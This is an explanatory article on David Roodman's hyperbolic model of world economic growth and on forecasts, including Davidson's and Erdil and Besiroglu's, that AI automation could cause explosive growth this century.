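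Noise alone delays Roodman's median explosion by only two or three years, though larger shocks would matter more. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) adds Brownian motion to an equation in which AI improves itself. In its simulations, large fluctuations could delay or cancel the singularity. The model describes the level of AI, with illustrative parameters, so it gives no separate estimate for world output. Ege Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff*, which takes its scale effect from Roodman and has no shocks in its growth equation, doesn't give one either.

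Longer memory delays the explosion by decades but does not prevent it. In 2019, GWP grew by 2.9% instead of the expected 7.1%. If this proportional shortfall fades with a half-life of 100 years, in the middle of the range that Müller and colleagues assume, and there are no new shocks, the explosion moves from 2044 to about 2073. A half-life of 50 years moves it to about 2068, and one of 150 years to 2075. A permanent shortfall delays it until about 2081.

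The forecast of Müller and colleagues does not explode because their model does not link growth to the size of the economy. Growth eventually returns to a fixed average, so output never becomes infinite, however persistent the departures from that average are. Output would eventually explode if growth instead returned to a rate that rose with output according to a power law.

The exact form of the link matters too. Roodman explains that in Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities, so growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity. Kendiukhov finds the same for AI if its growth rate rises with the logarithm of its level.

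A model in which the growth rate depends only on output, and rises with its logarithm, fits the historical data badly. If it matches the expected growth rates of Roodman's preferred fit in 10,000 BCE and 2019, it implies growth of about 4% a year in 1820, but GWP grew by only 0.8% a year over the next fifty years. Growth must have responded more weakly to output when output was low and more strongly later, as it does under a power law. A jump to a new growth phase would also produce this pattern.

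The models based on phases differ mainly in whether they predict another transition. If none occurs, growth stays near the current phase's rate or slows. A transition like the earlier ones would make output double in weeks, even though the model's equations contain no infinity. The historical record has two or three earlier transitions from which to estimate the chance of another.

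## What a forecast of infinite output means, and its use in forecasting AI

Output cannot be infinite, so the fitted equation must stop describing the world economy before its explosion date. Johansen and Sornette regard an infinity in a model as a sign that the real system is approaching an abrupt change. Roodman reasons that something the model could safely leave out earlier must begin to matter by then. This could be the time that investment takes, changes in how much people save and invest, or the energy and materials that production needs.

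### Infinite or merely enormous

The equation treats invention and investment as an endless series of tiny steps, each of which spreads through the whole economy at once. Roodman's companion article gives an example in which each step lasts a generation. All inputs start at 1, and output equals technology multiplied by the level of the other inputs. In each generation, society adds to every input an amount equal to output at the start of that generation. The inputs grow from 1 to 2, 6 and then 42, so output grows from 1 to 4, 36 and then 1,764. Output is still finite after any number of generations. If society invested continuously at the same rates, output would become infinite by the end of the first generation.

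With delays, the model therefore no longer predicts infinite output, but it still predicts rapid growth. Roodman suggests that the continuous equation may be a good approximation when the economy grows by 1% a year, but perhaps not when it grows by 1% an hour. The table projects the preferred fit forward from 2019, without noise or depreciation.

| GWP compared with 2019 | Doubling time at that point | Time left until infinity |
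|---|---|---|
| Same | 9.7 years | 25 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 7 years |
| 100 times | 9 months | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 11 weeks | 7 months |
| 400,000 times | 3 days | 1 week |

Growth reaches 1% an hour only in the last row. Forecasters who study AI call growth above 30% a year explosive. The model reaches that rate when GWP is a little over ten times its 2019 level, about seven years before output becomes infinite in the model. A forecast of explosive growth therefore does not depend on the part of the curve where the equation is least believable.

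Roodman's second candidate is harder to quantify. In the multi-input model, society invests the same shares of output whatever the circumstances. This assumption may do little harm in an economy that settles down to steady growth, but people in an economy that was taking off would surely change their plans. It is unclear whether they would save more or less. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI note that saving could rise if AI makes investment more profitable, or fall because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

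The third candidate is physical. The economy runs on usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior, but standard growth models omit this and assume that production uses machines, workers and land without depleting them.

Physical limits rule out infinite output, but they may be far above current output. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight supplies roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. With no gains in efficiency, output could therefore grow almost a hundredfold before land ran out and about a thousandfold before energy did. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. These are generous upper bounds, since reaching them would mean building on all habitable land or capturing all sunlight. Some other resource could run out much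 sooner.

### Growth that destroys its own resources

In Roodman's usual multi-input model, the stock of natural resources is fixed, which slows growth but does not prevent an explosion. For a final simulation, Roodman let the stock change:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

R is the stock of natural resources and Y is output. The first term is natural recovery, at 0.1% a year, and the second is damage from economic activity. If technology does not change the damage per unit of output, the stock grows while output is less than a tenth of the stock and shrinks once output exceeds that level.

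Everything else is the same as in the run that explodes around 1800. At first the resources slowly build up, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. The growing economy then depletes them much faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero almost at once.

The collapse is sudden because resources have an exponent of only 0.1 in the production function. Losing half of them lowers output by 7%, and losing 99.9% lowers it by half. The other inputs can therefore keep growing, and the damage can keep increasing, until almost no resources are left. With no resources, output is zero, however many machines and workers there are.

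Roodman hopes that this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the damage, which the model does not include. But the run shows that a model in which every input depends on output can produce a long stasis and a takeoff without producing an infinity. The infinities in simpler versions are therefore no reason to reject the whole family of models.

Roodman concludes more broadly that the infinities are a sign of instability more than of endless growth. World output might rise sharply, fall sharply, or do one after the other, and economists may have paid too much attention to steady growth because growth happened to be fairly steady over the last two centuries.

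This conclusion goes beyond the estimates. The fitted equation makes a permanent decline from the 2019 level of output almost impossible, so the fit provides no support for a collapse. The predicted collapse comes from an additional equation with illustrative parameters. The case for instability in both directions is theoretical and includes no probabilities.

### What one history can say about the odds

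Roodman presents the fitted model as an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An outside view is based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. A builder estimating how long a project will take could add up its planned stages, which is an inside view, or look up how long such projects usually take, which is an outside view. Kahneman and Tversky found that adding an outside view to an inside one makes forecasts more accurate.

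For the world economy, the inside view is that output will grow by 2.5% a year or less. Roodman argues only that we may learn something from the conflict between this view and the outside view, not that the outside view should replace it.

An outside view needs a set of comparable cases, but there is only one world history, so the model treats the 35 intervals between observations as the cases. They are comparable only if the same equation governs all of them, so that the growth of Bronze Age farming is informative about the 2030s after adjusting for the size of the economy. None of the intervals started with GWP above 54 trillion dollars. The intervals are also not independent. If the correlation of 0.47 between successive quantiles fades geometrically, the 35 intervals contain about as much information about the average as 13 independent ones.

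The result also depends on how far back the data go. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to series with later and later starting dates. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% when the data started in 1300 or earlier, but not when they started in 1600.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a much less extreme base rate from the same history. World growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold, or by 1.5 powers of ten, since the agricultural era began. During that time one bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth, has interrupted the acceleration. They apply a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. The chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again is then

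1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

One past event is a weak basis for estimating a probability, but the estimate at least allows for a break in the pattern, unlike the fitted equation.

A single history is better evidence of what can happen than of how likely it is. According to Davidson's reading of Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each time, anyone who had ruled out growth above the previous record would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to dismiss another tenfold increase, but it does not make one probable.

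### Machines in place of people

A forecast of faster growth is more convincing when paired with a possible cause. In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Falling fertility interrupted this loop. Machines that could do the work of both labourers and researchers would restore it, because a society can always spend more of its output on machines.

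Roodman therefore considers AI the most plausible cause of a new explosion. In 2020 he wrote that nobody had yet built machines as good as people at making and carrying out plans in complex situations. AI agents can now carry out long technical projects with little help, so such machines are much less remote than they were.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how such machines would change the feedback. Let K be the stock of machines, including those that replace workers, and A the level of technology:

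Y = A·K^β

Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32%. If society invests fixed shares of output in machines and research, 1% more output leads to 1% more of each, which together raise output by (β + 0.32)%. Growth accelerates if this is more than 1%, which requires β to be above 0.68.

Today, with people still needed for most work, the exponent on capital, β, is about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, so the feedback dies out. If machines could do all the work, doubling their number would double output, so β would be 1 and the sum would be 1.32. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

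Growth could even become explosive without better technology, if machines that replace workers were cheap enough. In a second model by Erdil and Besiroglu, output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of a machine that does one person's work is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society invests. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Society would then need to invest 20% of its output, which is within the normal range for Western countries. If the brain requires ten times as many calculations, society would have to invest everything it produces, so growth could not become explosive until computing got cheaper. The cost also excludes robot bodies, which physical work would require.

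People outside AI have also reached the basic result. The newsletter Faster, Please! quotes the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones, who wrote in 2014 that incomes could become infinite in finite time if capital could replace labour entirely.

A common reply is that people have expected too much of new technologies before. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that includes Besiroglu, the sceptical side points out that US growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century, even though electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed the material world. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a good reason to doubt that a typical invention will speed up growth. But none of those inventions let a society produce more labour by spending more money, as AI might.

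### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The arguments above assume that machines can do nearly everything. If they can do only some tasks, the rest may hold back the whole economy. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ = 0, no amount of one task can make up for less of another, and when σ = 1, the production function is Cobb-Douglas.

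Suppose that machines can do unlimited amounts of some tasks, and people must still do a fraction f of all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the resulting increase in output can be written as

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

This assumes that workers and other resources move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they do not move, the exponent is σ/(1−σ). The table gives the increase for a few values.

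| Tasks left for people | σ | Output multiplies by, if nobody moves | Output multiplies by, if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Economists who expect modest effects have something like the first row in mind. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI takes over all cognitive work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. According to the post, changes of this size are likely to take a few decades, partly because organisations and political systems adapt slowly. Spread over 20 to 30 years, a 19% increase adds 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also give slow growth if automation continues at its past pace in US business.

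Erdil and Besiroglu regard an elasticity of 0.5 as more realistic, citing estimates for the US economy that range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and individual tasks may be much worse substitutes for one another. For example, a factory can't make up for having no deliveries by doing twice as much design work. Small differences in this elasticity account for much of the gap between forecasts of 19% and forecasts of a hundredfold increase.

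How long automation takes matters as much as its eventual effect. If AI raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, well short of explosive. For growth to average 30%, the same increase would have to happen within about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, about the same length of time. They add that growth would probably be uneven. Most of the gain would come near the end, when automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks, and growth could then be far above its average.

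Factories and power stations also take time to build. The fastest precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best year. Explosive growth would require twice that peak, though AI would help with the building.

Governments could also slow growth deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades in every country, because any one country could gain so much by dropping them. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but the bans failed because of smuggling.

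They rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI able to do most or all work arrives. Several small doubts add up, although less than if they were independent. For instance, if a low elasticity makes one bottleneck serious, it probably makes others serious too.

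The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes both this review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world has too little of the resources it now uses for the economy to become 30 times bigger. That would limit ordinary growth too, since an economy growing by 3.5% a year becomes 31 times as large in a century.

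### How Davidson arrived at 30%

The most detailed use of Roodman's model in AI forecasting is Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson describes the report as building on Roodman's work. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that by 2100 AI would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject such a forecast.

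Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commented on Roodman's drafts and prompted Davidson's study. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Karnofsky argued in 2021 that a rapidly growing digital workforce could massively expand output. That argument relies on machines replacing workers and does not need a curve fitted to ancient history.

Davidson's own probability of explosive growth by 2100 is about 30%. It comes from the following steps:

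1. The chance that, by 2080, AI can do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely is about 45%.
2. If so, the chance that this would lead to explosive growth in the absence of unforeseen bottlenecks is 80%.
3. The chance that no such bottleneck gets in the way is 75%.
4. If AI does not reach that level, the chance of explosive growth from some other cause is 2%.

The first three steps multiply to 27%, and the fourth adds about one percentage point.

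This calculation does not use Roodman's explosion date. Long-run history matters mainly in the second step, where it supports theories in which ideas drive growth. Because more output no longer leads to more people, Davidson would trust models like Roodman's again only if AI can replace workers.

Davidson gives Roodman's fit less weight, even as a pure extrapolation of the past, than an alternative called the growth multiplier model. This model divides history into periods during which GWP grows by a factor of 1.6, and calculates the factor by which the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To forecast, it starts from recent growth of about 3.5% a year and repeatedly multiplies the growth rate by one of these past factors, drawn at random with recent ones more likely to be chosen.

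The growth rate has typically risen by about 40% with each doubling of output. At that pace, going from 3.5% to 30% takes more than six doublings and a little over sixty years. With Davidson's preferred settings, the multiplier model gives a median date of 2093 for explosive growth and a 15% chance that it never happens. The median in Roodman's model is 2043. Davidson thinks the truth is probably in between, because the multiplier model treats the recent shortfall in growth as permanent.

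Davidson considers slow growth more likely than explosive growth. The report assigns a probability of about 40% to world income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year, mainly because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. It assigns 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 8% to a lasting rise to between 5% and 30%. Davidson says that on a different day the probability of explosive growth could have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

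The 45% estimate for the first step is the most out of date, and AI's rapid progress since 2021 is a reason to raise it. Raising it to 90% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a 54% chance of explosive growth, and raising it to 100% gives 60%. The remaining doubt is about how the economy would respond, and better AI does not automatically remove it.

Economists who reviewed the report mostly accepted that explosive growth was possible, but questioned how far it would go. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) called the report balanced. *Comments from reviewer* agreed that AI could cause explosive growth for some time, but expressed less confidence that it could last. Anton Korinek raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy connected to it did not. Whether that counted as explosive growth would depend partly on whose output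 is included in GWP. An economist interviewed for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* doubted the 30% growth rate, but accepted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring very rapid growth.

### The forecasts side by side

Most forecasts by economists imply almost no chance of explosive growth. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, which Davidson used as a benchmark, experts expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. None of them thought average growth had even a 10% chance of exceeding 6%.

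| Forecast | What it assumes | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's preferred fit | The same equation continues to hold | Almost 100% |
| Davidson's multiplier model | Growth changes as it did in the past, starting from its recent rate | A little over 50% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI that can do most or all work arrives this century | About 50% |
| Davidson's overall judgement | No fixed assumption about AI | About 30% |
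| Economists surveyed in 2018 | No fixed assumption about AI | Below 10%, and probably below 1% |

The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. It included a reminder of growth rates since 1900 but not of the longer acceleration, and it had no questions about AI or extreme outcomes. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Asking for average growth also hides a late takeoff, because seventy years of growth at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average out at about 5% a year. Still, 5% is near the top of the range the experts considered plausible, so the way the question was asked cannot explain all the difference.

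The economic data that Davidson reviewed showed little sign of an approaching takeoff. William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests for one, using figures such as wages, productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In US data up to 2014, five tests pointed away from explosive growth. In the other two, the trend was towards explosive growth, but so slow that it would arrive only around 2100.

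World growth has not sped up since then either, and the IMF's forecast for 2026 is less than half the rate that Roodman's equation implies. This is evidence against the equation as a guide to the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because in the task-based models growth can stay close to normal until machines take over the last tasks that limit it.
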